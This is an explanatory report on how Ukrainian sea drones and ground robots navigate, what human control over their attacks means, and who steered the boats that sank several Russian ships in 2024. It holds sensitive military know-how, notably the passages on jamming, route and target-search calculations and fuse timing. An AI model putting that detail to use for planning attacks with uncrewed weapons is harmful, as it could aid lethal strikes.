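# Navigation autonomy in Ukrainian sea drones and ground robots

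## The vehicles, the stages of a mission and what human control means

Ukraine has attacked Russian warships with uncrewed boats since 2022, and since 2024 its brigades have sent growing numbers of ground robots into areas where trucks and stretcher parties rarely survive. A sea drone, or uncrewed surface vessel (USV), is a boat with no one aboard, steered by a remote operator, an autopilot or each in turn. A ground robot, or uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), runs on wheels or tracks and carries loads, brings back the wounded, lays mines or fights. Both spend most of a mission travelling. A boat may cross hundreds of kilometres of open sea before it reaches a ship, and a robot may crawl for five or six hours towards a bunker. Software that handles the travel need not play any part in the attack, so it makes sense to consider the two separately.

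### Three fleets of boats

Three Ukrainian services run their own boats. Military intelligence has the Magura family, which its special unit Group 13 uses in combat. According to Sutton (2025), in *Overview Of Ukrainian Maritime Drones (USVs) Of The Russo-Ukrainian War*, work on it began in May 2022, when four engineers were ordered to "do something with enemy fleet". They cut down the hull of a six-metre fishing boat to make what was in effect a surface-running torpedo. Several prototypes later, they developed the Magura V5, a low boat full of explosives that became the unit's main type. The larger V7, which can carry air-to-air missiles, followed.

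The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), the domestic security agency, uses the Sea Baby sea drone. The public learned of it after the attack of 17 July 2023 on the Kerch Bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea. Some of these boats return from missions. One that the SBU gave to a war museum had sailed more than 4,000 km over several missions, according to the SBU's *Legendary Sea Baby drone handed over to Museum*.

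The navy's main boat is the Sargan-3000, or Seawolf, which the firm Nordex builds. *World’s First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success* (Sutton, 2026) describes versions with anti-aircraft missiles, with electronic-warfare equipment, and with a machine gun on a remote weapon station, a turret that an operator controls from a distance.

It is not always clear which service did what, especially early on. Sutton identifies the boats that raided Sevastopol harbour in October 2022 as the Magura V3, a military intelligence type. But The War Zone reported that the SBU took responsibility for the raid. An SBU officer known as "Hunter" also gave RBC-Ukraine a list of the agency's successes that includes both ships damaged there, each labelled "prototype". Perhaps the services shared their first boats. In *Sea Baby*, Sutton credited the boat used in the Kerch Bridge attack to the navy, though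 the SBU claimed that operation too.

### Ground robots

Ground robots have far more users. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion for them, according to Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. Kuzio (2026), in *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, counted about 200 models from 40 companies, and it is easier to sort them by job than by name:

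- Cargo robots carry food, water, fuel and ammunition. The large Murakha ("Ant") takes up to half a ton.
- Evacuation robots bring back the wounded, in some designs inside a steel capsule that the soldier crawls into.
- Engineering robots lay mines or clear them. The Zmiy ("Snake") sets mines off to open a path for troops.
- Gun-armed robots carry a machine gun or grenade launcher. The Liut, with a 7.62 mm machine gun, first saw use during Ukraine's 2024–2025 incursion into Russia's Kursk region.
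- One-way attack robots carry explosives to a target and blow up with it. The Ratel-S is small enough to drive under a tank or a bridge.

These are roles more than types of machine. A single model, the Vepryk, hauls cargo, evacuates casualties, lays mines and gives fire support, so the number of robots is a poor guide to how many of them fight. Probably few do. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*, reported in July that Roman Tkachenko, a co-founder of the manufacturer Tencore, described the combat share of its robots as "a very small number" compared with supply work.

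### From prototypes to mass use, 2022 to 2026

The raid on Sevastopol took place on 29 October 2022, about five months after the engineers started work. In 2023 the boats travelled further, reaching the intelligence ship *Ivan Khurs* far south of Crimea in May and the Kerch Bridge in July. Group 13's commander says in Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* that the unit sank the missile boat *Ivanovets*, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* and the corvette *Sergei Kotov* between February and early March 2024. Russia then sent helicopters and warplanes to hunt the uncrewed boats, so Ukrainian engineers armed the boats with guns and missiles. Russia also built uncrewed boats of its own. On 12 September 2026 a Sargan-3000 sank one of these with machine-gun fire. Sutton calls this the first time one uncrewed boat had destroyed another in combat.

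On land, the first carts went out in spring 2024, according to soldiers of NC-13, a strike unit of the 3rd Assault Brigade, whom Tamar Jacoby visited for Washington Monthly (2026). The carts took supplies forward and brought wounded men back. They were introduced because the spread of FPV drones, small aircraft whose pilots see through an onboard camera, had turned the front into a "kill zone" some 20 miles wide, where nothing visible from the air lasts more than a few minutes.

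Commanders were slower to trust armed robots, but NC-13 was sending them out regularly by spring 2025. That summer it used aerial drones and robots to capture a Russian position with almost no infantry, and at the end of the year it held a stretch of the line for 45 days with one machine-gun robot.

Mass use began in 2026. Units logged 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026). The monthly count has kept rising, and Farrell reported more than 31,000 missions of all kinds in October.

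### Transit, engagement and four decisions

A mission can have two stages, transit and engagement. Transit runs from launch to the area of the target or delivery point. During engagement, a person or software chooses a target, steers the vehicle to it and attacks. A supply run involves only transit. The attack that Jacoby watched from an NC-13 command room also ended during transit. Operators drove three explosive robots through the night towards a Russian bunker, but a Russian drone destroyed them a few kilometres short of it.

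Within those two parts, four decisions matter for the question of control.

1. Who sets the route? Before that night's mission, people in the command room pored over satellite images of fields and forests and plotted the robots' path themselves.
2. Who chooses the target? The boats that sank the *Tsezar Kunikov* had gone out after something else. New intelligence showed the ship heading towards them, and operators redirected the boats.
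3. Who authorises the attack? When a floating barrier blocks a harbour mouth, the operator judges whether the boats can get past. If they cannot, the operator commands the first boat to detonate and clear a way for the rest.
4. Who steers or aims at the end? In October 2026 a Sargan-3000 used its remote-controlled machine gun against a Shahed, a Russian attack drone that was itself under radio control. Vivdych (2026), in *Sea drone vs. air drone*, called the fight "operator against operator".

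People made all four decisions in these examples, but software can make some of them. A person can pick a ship and leave the final run to software, or software can drive a robot to a trench where a person takes over the gun. The *Tsezar Kunikov* case also shows that the target can be chosen during transit, so the two parts of a mission are less distinct than the definitions suggest.

### Why "autonomous" misleads

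The word "autonomous" means little unless it is clear which decision it refers to. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls it "imprecise, if not meaningless" to treat autonomy as a general attribute of a system rather than of particular tasks. It gives navigation as an example of a function that a military may automate without significant ethical, legal or strategic risk, and targeting as one that may cause greater concern. Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons, made much the same argument in War on the Rocks in 2015.

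Coverage of the war often doesn't specify which stages of a mission were autonomous. In late November 2026, a regiment of Ukraine's National Guard announced that a ground robot had covered nearly 20 km without human intervention. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* described this as an "autonomous combat mission". Soldiers had fixed the route beforehand and scanned it with a laser to build a three-dimensional model of the terrain. The robot then followed the route, using cameras and sensors to recognise the ground and detect obstacles. This is an advance in transit, but the article describes no attack.

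Cawley (2026), in *First ever battle between two autonomous naval drones 'won' by Ukraine*, uses both "autonomous" and "remote weapon turret" in one headline. The published specifications of the Magura V3 include the line "Autonomy: up to 60 hours", which almost certainly refers to how long the boat can stay at sea.

A single scale of autonomy works badly for these vehicles. A robot that drives itself but waits for an operator to fire would fall somewhere in the middle, and so would a robot that an operator drives but whose gun picks its own targets, though most people would consider the second far more troubling. Some writers nevertheless prefer a scale, and *Meaningful Human Command*, a 2026 paper on soldiers and robots, treats it as generally accepted that autonomy is a spectrum covering movement as well as functions such as identifying and engaging targets.

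*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more useful because it examines each function separately. It reports that AI is used for navigation, target recognition and target tracking, in systems that typically do not find, select and engage a target on their own.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine can attack without approval, but a person watching can stop it. If nobody can approve or stop an attack, the human is out of the loop.

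The US Department of Defense defines "in the loop" slightly differently in its Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. The category includes any weapon that attacks only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A fire-and-forget missile therefore qualifies, even though nobody steers it after launch.

None of these categories concerns the route. A robot could drive itself the whole way and still have a human in the loop if a person approves the shot. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, such as a self-driving supply cart, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, which may include a boat that someone steers into a ship's hull. It applies only to American forces, and there is no agreed international definition.

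Approving a strike can also give a person little control over it. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) set three conditions for meaningful control: an informed and conscious decision, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon with a trained operator. Someone who approves a strike from a frozen picture is in the loop but may not meet the second condition. Horowitz and Scharre do not require the person to see the target directly. In their view, a fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range, relying only on sensors and computers, has meaningful control.

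On-the-loop supervision has a different weakness, because the order to stop has to reach the vehicle. Russian forces use jamming, which drowns out radio and satellite-navigation signals. If the connection drops and the vehicle is not programmed to halt, it keeps operating without supervision.

Sutton credits Ukraine's success at sea largely to two-way satellite communications, mostly Starlink, because they let a person stay in the loop over long distances. In September 2025 he expected automation to make that less necessary eventually, but thought this was "some way off". NC-13's deputy commander told Jacoby that "only a man can pull the trigger", while other soldiers she met at the front looked forward to robots that find their own targets.

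### What the evidence can show

Nearly all public information about these machines comes from people with a reason to shape it, including makers and developers who want to sell or impress. When the SBU showed a new Sea Baby in October 2025, UNITED24 Media reported that it had a machine-gun mount with automatic target capture. This establishes that the agency advertised the function, but not whether any crew has used it. Tkachenko's remark about combat robots deserves more trust because it contradicts the sales pitch.

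The services publicise their successes. Ukrainska Pravda's write-up of the Group 13 briefing reports that Ukrainian forces struck the *Ivan Khurs* in 2023. Sutton calls the same attack unsuccessful and suspects that some boats in it, or in a second failed attack that June, had stopped working before Russian gunners hit them.

Official numbers need similar care. A unit earns points towards new equipment for each successful robot mission it logs, which gives it a reason to overreport, and a total of completed missions does not show how many robots never arrived. Counts of enemy losses can also be inconsistent. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) gives that figure alongside the General Staff's own tally of 3,213 since 2022. The two may count different things, such as hits and confirmed losses.

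Most failures stay secret, and some become known only through Russian sources. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays an attack by 28 armed robots. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated it. Russian sources have reasons to publicize such a result. Jacoby's account is valuable because an outsider watched the whole mission and saw it fail. NC-13 told her that 75 percent of its robots reach their targets and complete their missions, a figure that one failed mission does not refute but that outsiders cannot check.

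In July 2026 the navy announced that a Sargan-3000 had sunk the patrol ship *Izumrud*, "without disclosing further details" (The Kyiv Independent, *'Revenge is inevitable'*). It later released a satellite image of the ship partly under water (The Insider, *Ukraine reports sinking FSB patrol ship Izumrud*). The image is good evidence of a hit, but it doesn't show who chose the ship or steered the boat. The same is true of the night footage of a Sargan's second win over a Russian boat, which *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud* (Zoria, 2026) covered in November.

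Wreckage can help show that a drone flew without an operator. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian investigators concluded that it had flown with no human control. They based this partly on the drones they examined, which carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator (Meduza 2026, citing *The New York Times*). Finding an antenna would not have proved that anyone was using it. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that attacks without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, so the cases in which a machine made the decision could be the hardest to document.

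## How sea drones find their way across the Black Sea

Ukraine's Group 13 runs its sea drones on autopilot for most of a mission, and its soldiers steer them directly in the attack, according to NV's *How Ukrainian naval drones force Russian fleet to abandon Crimea* (2024). The unit's commander, "Thirteen", explained this to journalists in spring 2024 while showing them a Magura V5 on a lake.

In *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine’s Success in the Black Sea*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Sutton instead emphasised human navigation and targeting "throughout the entire mission". The two accounts are probably compatible, since an operator who can take the controls at any moment doesn't have to hold them for 12 hours. The US Navy ran its Lightfish boat in much the same way on a 4,000-mile voyage to Portugal. According to NIWC Atlantic, the naval engineering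 centre involved, the crew kept its hands off the controls during the crossing while engineers followed the boat through its cameras and live data.

### Planning the route

When the SBU started its boat programme in 2022, nobody in the agency had experience at sea. The navy's commander, Oleksii Neizhpapa, lent it a small group of specialists. They taught drone operators how to get through storms and plot routes from old pilot maps, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Sea drones, Elon Musk, and high-precision missiles* (2024). By July, the boats were covering 200–300 km in trials. The first mission, in September, failed when the satellite connection stopped working near Crimea, but two boats returned with data on navigation and communications. The SBU and the navy set up a laboratory to study the data.

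Russia has tried to obtain the routes. The SBU announced the arrest of a serviceman in the navy's drone brigade who was supposed to pass on where the boats were stored and which routes they took. This suggests that at least part of a route is planned before launch, since an informant can't reveal a course that an operator chooses along the way.

### Working out where the boat is

The published specifications of the Magura V3, which Sutton reproduces, list its navigation methods as "automatic GNSS, inertial, visual". RBC-Ukraine (2024) attributed the same line to the later Magura V5 but traced the figures to a government release from November 2022, about six months before the V5 became public. The list therefore describes the V3, though the V5 probably has all three methods too.

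Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) include the American GPS and its Russian, European and Chinese counterparts. A receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites and calculates its position from the differences, usually to within a few metres. Each fix is independent of the last, so errors don't build up over a long voyage. But the signals are so faint when they reach the surface that a fairly low-power transmitter near a harbour can jam them.

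Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, so jamming doesn't affect it. Sensors measure the boat's acceleration and rotation many times a second. Starting from the last good fix, a computer adds up the accelerations to get speed and direction, then adds up the speeds to get a position. These sums also accumulate sensor errors. If an acceleration sensor constantly reads too high by an amount *b*, the position is off by roughly ½*bt*² after a time *t*. An error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of the pull of gravity, puts the position off by 45 m after five minutes and 180 m after ten. Over longer periods the error grows in a more complicated way, and errors in the rotation sensors matter more. Inertial navigation can therefore guide a small boat through a patch of jamming, but it is much less useful for crossing a sea.

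Boats therefore usually combine inertial and satellite navigation. The C-Enduro, a slow British-built boat for long voyages, carries an inertial system with a built-in satellite receiver, according to Janes. The receiver keeps correcting the inertial estimate of the boat's position while the satellite signal is good. When the signal disappears, the boat relies on the inertial estimate alone until the next satellite fix.

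"Visual" is the vaguest item on the list. It could mean software that recognises a coastline, or just a person watching a screen. In the Sevastopol raid of October 2022, it was a person. The boats lost GPS inside the harbour when Russian forces switched on their jammers, and could then navigate only by the onboard optical channel. A member of the team told Ukrainska Pravda that Neizhpapa, who grew up in Sevastopol, directed the boats through the bays from the command bunker. According to the same account, communications almost vanished at that moment. That can't be entirely right, because some picture must have reached the bunker for the admiral to know where to turn.

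Software may do more of this now. *The autonomous navy* (Kaminski, Bury and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ukrainian boats combine satellite and inertial navigation with algorithms that match camera or sonar data to the coastline or the seabed. The published lists for the Magura V3 and V5 don't include sonar. Both matching techniques would work best near land, because the middle of the Black Sea has no landmarks on the surface and a nearly flat floor about 2,000 m down.

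Pilots of aerial drones have the same problem. Euromaidan Press' *No GPS, no landmarks* describes radio beacons that a foundation and its partners have placed for them along the coast from Ochakiv to Izmail. The beacons let an operator track an aircraft and bring it home even when GPS is jammed. Boats could presumably use something similar, at least close to the Ukrainian coast.

### From waypoints to steering

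Knowing the position is only half the job. An autopilot has to turn a list of stored positions, or waypoints, into movements of the steering and throttle. In a typical system, it repeats these steps several times a second:

1. It draws a line from the last waypoint to the next and calculates how far the boat has strayed to one side.
2. It picks a heading that will bring the boat back to the line gradually, since a sharp turn would make it weave from side to side.
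3. It compares this with the boat's actual heading and moves the rudder. The Maguras have jet-ski drives, so in their case a nozzle turns the jet of water instead.
4. It adjusts the throttle to hold the planned speed against wind and waves.
5. Once the boat comes within a set distance of the waypoint, it switches to the next one.

A good autopilot also corrects for steady forces such as currents. If a current of 1 km/h runs across the path of a boat travelling at 40 km/h, the autopilot has to point the bow about 1.4 degrees into the current. Otherwise, the boat would drift 1 km to the side every hour.

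Military intelligence and the Magura's developers keep technical details secret, so it isn't publicly known how closely the boat's autopilot follows this pattern. The C-Enduro has modes for following a line, holding a position and staying within a set boundary. Holding a position would be valuable to a sea drone that has to wait for a ship, but the Magura's published specifications aren't detailed enough to show whether it has this mode.

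A Black Sea crossing can take about 12 hours. With an autopilot, the operator doesn't have to steer the boat personally over long stretches of open water, as StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Naval Drones Updated* explains. Engineers have shown that a boat can be steered by hand for shorter periods. In autumn 2022, they demonstrated a prototype to military intelligence on a reservoir near Kyiv, and its track on the map spelled out the well-known obscene reply to a Russian warship. Someone steered it by hand for about three hours and ended up with sore fingers, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Target and eliminate* (2024).

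An operator still stays on duty. "Borets", the general in charge of uncrewed systems at military intelligence, described a desk with two computers, a control panel and a chair comfortable enough to sit in "for a day or two". During the attack on the *Tsezar Kunikov*, the operators sat in Kyiv, over 1,000 km from the ship. The SBU uses vans as control posts. *Ukraine unveils upgraded sea drone for Black Sea strike missions* (Lukatsky and Gatopoulos, 2025) describes a mobile control centre with a bank of screens, and the SBU general "Hunter" says in RBC-Ukraine's *Drone that changed naval warfare* (2025) that such posts can work while moving.

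Hunter also says that one system can coordinate dozens of boats at once. If so, the boats must do much of their own steering on the way, unless each has its own pilot.

Operators use the same controls for travel and attack. In 2023, a pilot showed CNN a briefcase console with joysticks, levers, screens and covered switches, one labelled "blast". An operator can spend hours watching the autopilot follow a set course, then take the joystick for the final run.

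### The links and what they carry

An operator needs a connection to watch the boat or take control of it. The satellite link carries video and data on the boat's position and condition to the operator, and steering commands or new waypoints to the boat. Sidharth Kaushal, a researcher at RUSI, says in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) that the satellite antennas help operators guide the boats and view video to classify targets.

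These kinds of traffic need very different amounts of bandwidth. The Magura V3 can send up to three high-definition video streams, which would take up nearly all of the connection, while a new waypoint is only a few numbers. In principle, an operator with a poor link could still redirect a boat during transit, but would struggle to identify a ship or aim at a particular part of its hull.

The best look inside a boat came in November 2023, when Russian forces recovered a largely intact Magura V5 on the Crimean coast. Kyiv Post reported that open-source analysts studying the photographs identified two Starlink antennas and a third satellite antenna from the American firm Kymeta. The boat also carried a mobile-phone router with two SIM cards and a range of up to 40 km, which could connect it to the mobile internet near shore, presumably through a Russian-controlled network off Crimea. A Linux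 computer ran the boat. Russian examiners called the electronics messy and unreliable, but Kyiv Post discounts that opinion given how many ships such boats have hit.

The declared specifications also include a mesh radio with an aerial repeater. In a mesh, each radio passes on messages for the others, so a signal can travel in several hops. The Earth's curvature limits the range of each hop. As a rule of thumb, two antennas at heights *h*₁ and *h*₂ in metres can reach each other over about 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres. Two boats with antennas a metre above the water could connect over about 8 km, while an aircraft at 1,000 m could reach a boat about 130 km away.

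In June 2022 the SBU tried replacing the relay aircraft with several boats along a route, each acting as a repeater for the next. By the same rule of thumb, a 500 km route would need about 60 boats. An airborne relay is more realistic near the coast, but long missions have had no real substitute for satellites. Russia has run into the same limit. The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Drone Boats Fitted With Illicit Starlink Terminals* reported in 2026 that Russian boats had used illicit Starlink terminals.

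After the failure of September 2022, both services added backups. The Magura's developers duplicated almost all communication and control functions, so if one channel fails, another takes over. By January 2024 the SBU's newest boats had three interconnected systems. A second Starlink antenna helps if gunfire destroys the first, but not if the Starlink network is unavailable in the area.

The captured boat may not be typical of the fleet. Thirteen told Ukrainska Pravda that his unit studies the jamming around each target and equips the boats accordingly.

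### Ranges and speeds

The first public figures for the Magura V5 date from an arms fair in Istanbul in July 2023. Militarnyi's *MAGURA V5 marine drone developed in Ukraine* (2023) gives a range of 450 nautical miles (833 km), a cruising speed of 22 knots (41 km/h) and a maximum of 42 knots (78 km/h). A year later, Ukrainian officials at the Eurosatory exhibition in Paris handed out a brochure with higher figures. Felstead (2024), in *MAGURA V5, scourge of the Russian navy, makes an appearance in Paris*, quotes a range of 960 km, a cruising speed of 45 km/h and a burst speed of 101 km/h (nearly 55 knots). Janes (2024) covered the same exhibition but still gave a range of 450 nautical miles. Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Presents Magura W6P Reconnaissance Naval Drone* gives a third top speed, 50 knots when fully loaded.

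The boat may have improved, as Thirteen says it does after each mission. But the longer range could also be a conversion error. The original 450 nautical miles equal 518 ordinary miles, and someone who mistook those for nautical miles would have got 959 km, almost exactly the brochure's figure. This may be a coincidence, and it doesn't explain the higher speeds. Still, people close to the boats give figures near the original range. A Magura pilot told Ataman, Pleitgen and Tarasova-Markina in February 2024 that the range was around 800 km, and NV gave almost 800 km that May. For planning or comparison, 800 km seems the safer number.

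The SBU's spokesperson said that from April 2024 its Sea Baby could reach targets over 1,000 km away, according to Nordot. Nordot also reports that the Mamai, a faster SBU boat with a smaller warhead, has a top speed of 110 km/h. In October 2025 the SBU announced a new Sea Baby with a range of over 1,500 km (SSU (2025)). Military intelligence had already claimed about the same range for the Magura V7, according to Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Reveals Capabilities of Magura v7 Marine Drones* (2025).

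| Boat | Range | Cruising speed | Maximum speed | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magura V5, 2023 figures | 833 km | 41 km/h | 78 km/h | Militarnyi |
| Magura V5, 2024 brochure | 960 km | 45 km/h | 101 km/h | Felstead |
| Magura V7, 2025 | 1,500 km | 43 km/h | at least 72 km/h | Militarnyi |
| Sea Baby, October 2025 | over 1,500 km | not stated | not stated | SSU |

Range is the total distance a boat can cover on its fuel. A boat that blows up with its target can use all of that distance to get there, but one that has to return can use only half. This is presumably why the figures from November 2022 give a total range of 800 km but an "operating range" of 400 km. A reusable Sea Baby with a range of 1,500 km could reach a target about 750 km away and return.

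At cruising speed, the Magura V5 would cover its 833 km range in about 20 hours, but its 2022 specifications list an endurance of up to 60 hours, so it must spend the rest of that time running slowly or drifting with the engine off. This ability to wait matters for a boat that hunts ships. The pursuit of the *Sergei Kotov*, for example, lasted almost two days. The V7 can operate for at least 48 hours, or up to seven days with a generator.

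Weather also restricts where and when a boat can go. The V5 can handle waves of up to 2 m, and the larger V7 up to 3 m. The early boats' operating season ran roughly from late March to early November.

As with the Sea Baby's automatic target capture, listing a function does not prove that it has been used in combat. The 2024 brochure advertises automatic target tracking and operation under jamming, and the SBU says its newest boat has a "modern navigation system" but does not describe it. Crews' accounts are better evidence. Thirteen describes autopilots in real missions, and the Sevastopol account describes navigation by camera after the loss of GPS. Neither Thirteen nor Borets has described a mission in which inertial navigation kept a boat on course through jamming, though it has probably happened.

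### A 500 km route, to a bridge and to a ship

The type of target matters so much because a boat takes hours to reach it. At 40 km/h, close to the V5's cruising speed, a 500 km trip takes 12.5 hours.

A bridge has known coordinates that will not change, so the crew can store the whole route before launch. Over 500 km, a constant, uncorrected heading error of 1 degree would put the boat about 8.7 km to one side (500 km multiplied by the sine of 1 degree), enough to miss any harbour entrance. Regular satellite fixes let the autopilot correct the drift before it grows that large. If jamming begins only 20 km from the target, the same heading error would put the boat about 350 m off course. A person looking through the camera could correct that, as could software that recognised the bridge.

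Stored waypoints can be enough to bring a boat to a bridge or a port, but Ukraine hasn't necessarily relied on them for the last stretch. In The Telegraph's *How we blew up Russia's Kerch bridge*, Brigadier General Ivan Lukashevych, the SBU officer also known as Hunter, described guiding a boat into the Kerch Bridge himself in July 2023.

A warship moving at 22 km/h (about 12 knots) can travel 275 km during the boat's 12.5-hour trip. If the crew knew only the ship's position at launch, the ship could be anywhere within 275 km of that position by the time the boat arrived. On open water, that area would be nearly 240,000 square kilometres, more than half the area of the Black Sea. More accurate navigation would not help, because it would only bring the boat closer to the ship's old position.

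Chasing the ship may not work either. If it had sailed directly away from the boat the whole time, the boat would gain only 18 km on it an hour. Catching up would take another 15 hours and bring the total distance to about 1,100 km, beyond even the brochure's range for the V5. The attack on the *Ivan Khurs* in May 2023 came close to this limit. The boats sailed over 500 km to reach the ship and then followed it for about six hours under fire, and some ran out of fuel.

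A boat could search when it arrives, but it sits very low, and a camera half a metre above the water has a horizon only 2.5 km away. In clear air, the camera might still see the top of a 20-metre superstructure from about 18 km. Radar has a longer range. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new Magura W6P naval drone won't kamikaze*, the radar on the W6P, a patrol version that does not make suicide attacks, can detect ships up to 30 km away, or somewhat less because the antenna is so low, and small boats within 7 km.

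Even with that radar, the boat needs a recent report of the ship's position. A ship moving at 22 km/h travels 30 km in about 80 minutes, so if the boat heads straight for the last reported position and the report is older than that on arrival, the ship may already be out of detection range. The boat covers about 55 km in those 80 minutes. A crew could therefore let the autopilot handle the first 445 km using an old estimate, as long as someone sent a fresh position for the last 55 km.

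The original target of the *Tsezar Kunikov* mission was a convoy, which began to move a few hours before the Ukrainian boats arrived. In three hours, a ship at 22 km/h covers 66 km, more than twice the range of the W6P's radar. Borets told Ukrainska Pravda that quick decisions matter most when a plan fails like this. Group 13 receives reports on Russian ships from several sources, and according to NV, its soldiers take direct control after learning that a target has left port.

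## Who steered the boats in attacks on ships

Most public information about who steers a Magura during an attack comes from one man, the commander of Group 13, known as Thirteen, who spoke to CNN in February 2024, the BBC in March, NV in May and AFP in June. CNN introduced him only as a drone pilot with the call sign "13", but its interview is almost certainly not independent support for the later ones. He has reason to praise his pilots, and the unit has reasons to keep quiet about its software. Still, he has told much the same story each time, and the videos and Russian accounts of three sinkings in early 2024 mostly fit it.

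### The commander's account

He told Ataman and colleagues of CNN that a pilot keeps watching even when the boats follow a programmed route, and they paraphrased him as saying that the final run is "often controlled manually". He compared the steering to jeweller's work, because a slight squeeze of the controls can be enough to lose the boat. According to NV, his pilots also had to learn to allow for momentum, wind, waves and the target's movement.

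BBC's *Ukraine war* describes the last few minutes of an attack. Russian crews defend their ships with heavy machine guns, and at night they fire tracer rounds, which glow in flight, to correct their aim. The Ukrainian pilots see the glow through the boat's camera. Thirteen said the pilots use it to work out where the fire is coming from and which way to turn. A hunt can last for days, and he said it left him "as exhausted as a squeezed lemon".

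A mishap in June 2024 is consistent with hands-on control. Thirteen was steering a Magura by joystick on a lake for AFP journalists when they distracted him and the boat drifted towards the shore, according to an AFP report carried by Kyiv Post. He complained that someone should have told him, since the rocks could have damaged the boat. It was not holding its position by itself, although it may have a mode for this that he hadn't switched on.

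The console he showed the BBC has a red toggle switch for "manual detonation", but pilots may not set off every charge by hand. StrategyPage's *Special Operations* reports that Maguras also have contact fuses at the bow, which set off the charge when the boat hits something. StrategyPage is a weaker source than the interviews, but the claim is plausible. At its 2023 top speed of 78 km/h, a boat covers nearly 22 metres a second, so a pilot who pressed the switch half a second early would set off the charge about 11 metres short of the hull. The switch makes more sense for jobs without a clean impact, such as blowing a gap in a floating barrier. If a fuse sets off the charge, the pilot authorises the explosion by steering into the ship and makes no separate decision to fire.

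### The *Ivanovets*, 1 February 2024

The pilot told CNN that ten boats took part in the attack on the missile boat *Ivanovets* and that six of them hit it. Lieutenant General Kyrylo Budanov, then head of military intelligence, also claimed six hits. The agency's own 128-second video appears to show only three, according to TWZ's *Ukraine Sinks Russian Navy Missile Corvette In Drone Boat Attack*, and a Russian military channel also counted three. A Telegram account with Russian military links put the number of boats at nine, according to BBC's *Black Sea*.

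The video probably leaves out at least one hit. In TWZ's description, one boat comes up on the ship's right side, turns sharply left and explodes at the stern. Another zigzags through cannon fire and hits the left side near the stern. About ten seconds later, a third boat runs into a large existing hole in the middle of the left side, where neither of the earlier boats seems to have hit. One more hit would bring the total to four, still short of six.

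The video doesn't show who was steering. The zigzags look like the work of a pilot, and an article from the U.S. Naval Institute interprets them as "chasing splashes", an old destroyer tactic in which the helmsman steers towards where the last shots landed, because the enemy gunner has just corrected his aim away from there. This agrees well with what Thirteen said about tracer. But a program can also make a boat weave, and Ataman and colleagues watched a Magura make tight turns at speed on autopilot. Better evidence for a pilot is that the man who described manual final runs to CNN had taken part in this attack.

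Budanov told TWZ that his department had "planned and carried out the destruction" of the *Ivanovets*, and Ukrainska Pravda describes an ambush while the ship was on patrol. People had apparently chosen the ship, or at least its patrol area, before the boats left. The attack was more than 200 km from the nearest Ukrainian port, so the crew probably used the autopilot for much of the route, as Thirteen says it does on most missions. Neither outlet names the person who gave the final order.

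### The *Tsezar Kunikov*, 14 February 2024

Two weeks later, boats that had set out after a convoy sank the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* instead. Borets described the change of target soon afterwards, and Thirteen did so in December 2025. Both said that people chose the new target and sent the boats to it. In this case, choosing the route and choosing the target were almost the same decision.

The operators in Kyiv were probably closer to the ship than the 1,000 km Ukrainska Pravda gives. The ship sank near Alupka, a Crimean resort about 720 km from Kyiv in a straight line. The difference hardly matters for control by satellite.

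The most detailed account of the attack is Russian. It circulated on social media in March 2024 with a video from a crew member's camera, and TWZ's *Russian Ship Under Drone Boat Attack Seen In Dramatic Onboard Video* quotes it at length. According to the account, ten boats attacked over about 20 minutes. The crew destroyed the first four. The fifth hit the stern and stopped the ship, and the next four hit the left side one after another, the last partly inside a hole that an earlier boat had made. The tenth stayed back and observed the sinking, then tried to attack a tug accompanying the ship, but the people on the tug destroyed it.

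TWZ could not verify this account, but several details match other evidence. Budanov also reported five hits, and residents of the Crimean coast heard five explosions. The Ukrainian video ends with the ship lying on its side, presumably filmed from the tenth boat. Plunkett, in *Ukraine sinks another Russian landing ship*, could make out at least two explosions on the left side in that video. An unofficial Russian source also has little reason to exaggerate the success of a Ukrainian attack.

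Kyiv Post wrote early on that the ship appeared to take no defensive action, but the onboard video shows crew members firing at the boats. Military intelligence chooses which parts of its footage to release, and the full recordings might well show who was steering.

If the story about the tug is true, a pilot or software also picked a second target within minutes of the first ship's sinking. A pilot watching through the camera could easily have done that. Software could have done it only if its developers had prepared it to look for other vessels, and neither Borets nor Thirteen describes such a capability.

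### The *Sergei Kotov*, 5 March 2024

Group 13 damaged the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov* twice in 2023 before sinking it on the third attempt. NV reports that all eight boats attacked and five hit. Thirteen later said in a briefing that five boats immobilised the ship and then sank it, presumably counting only the hits.

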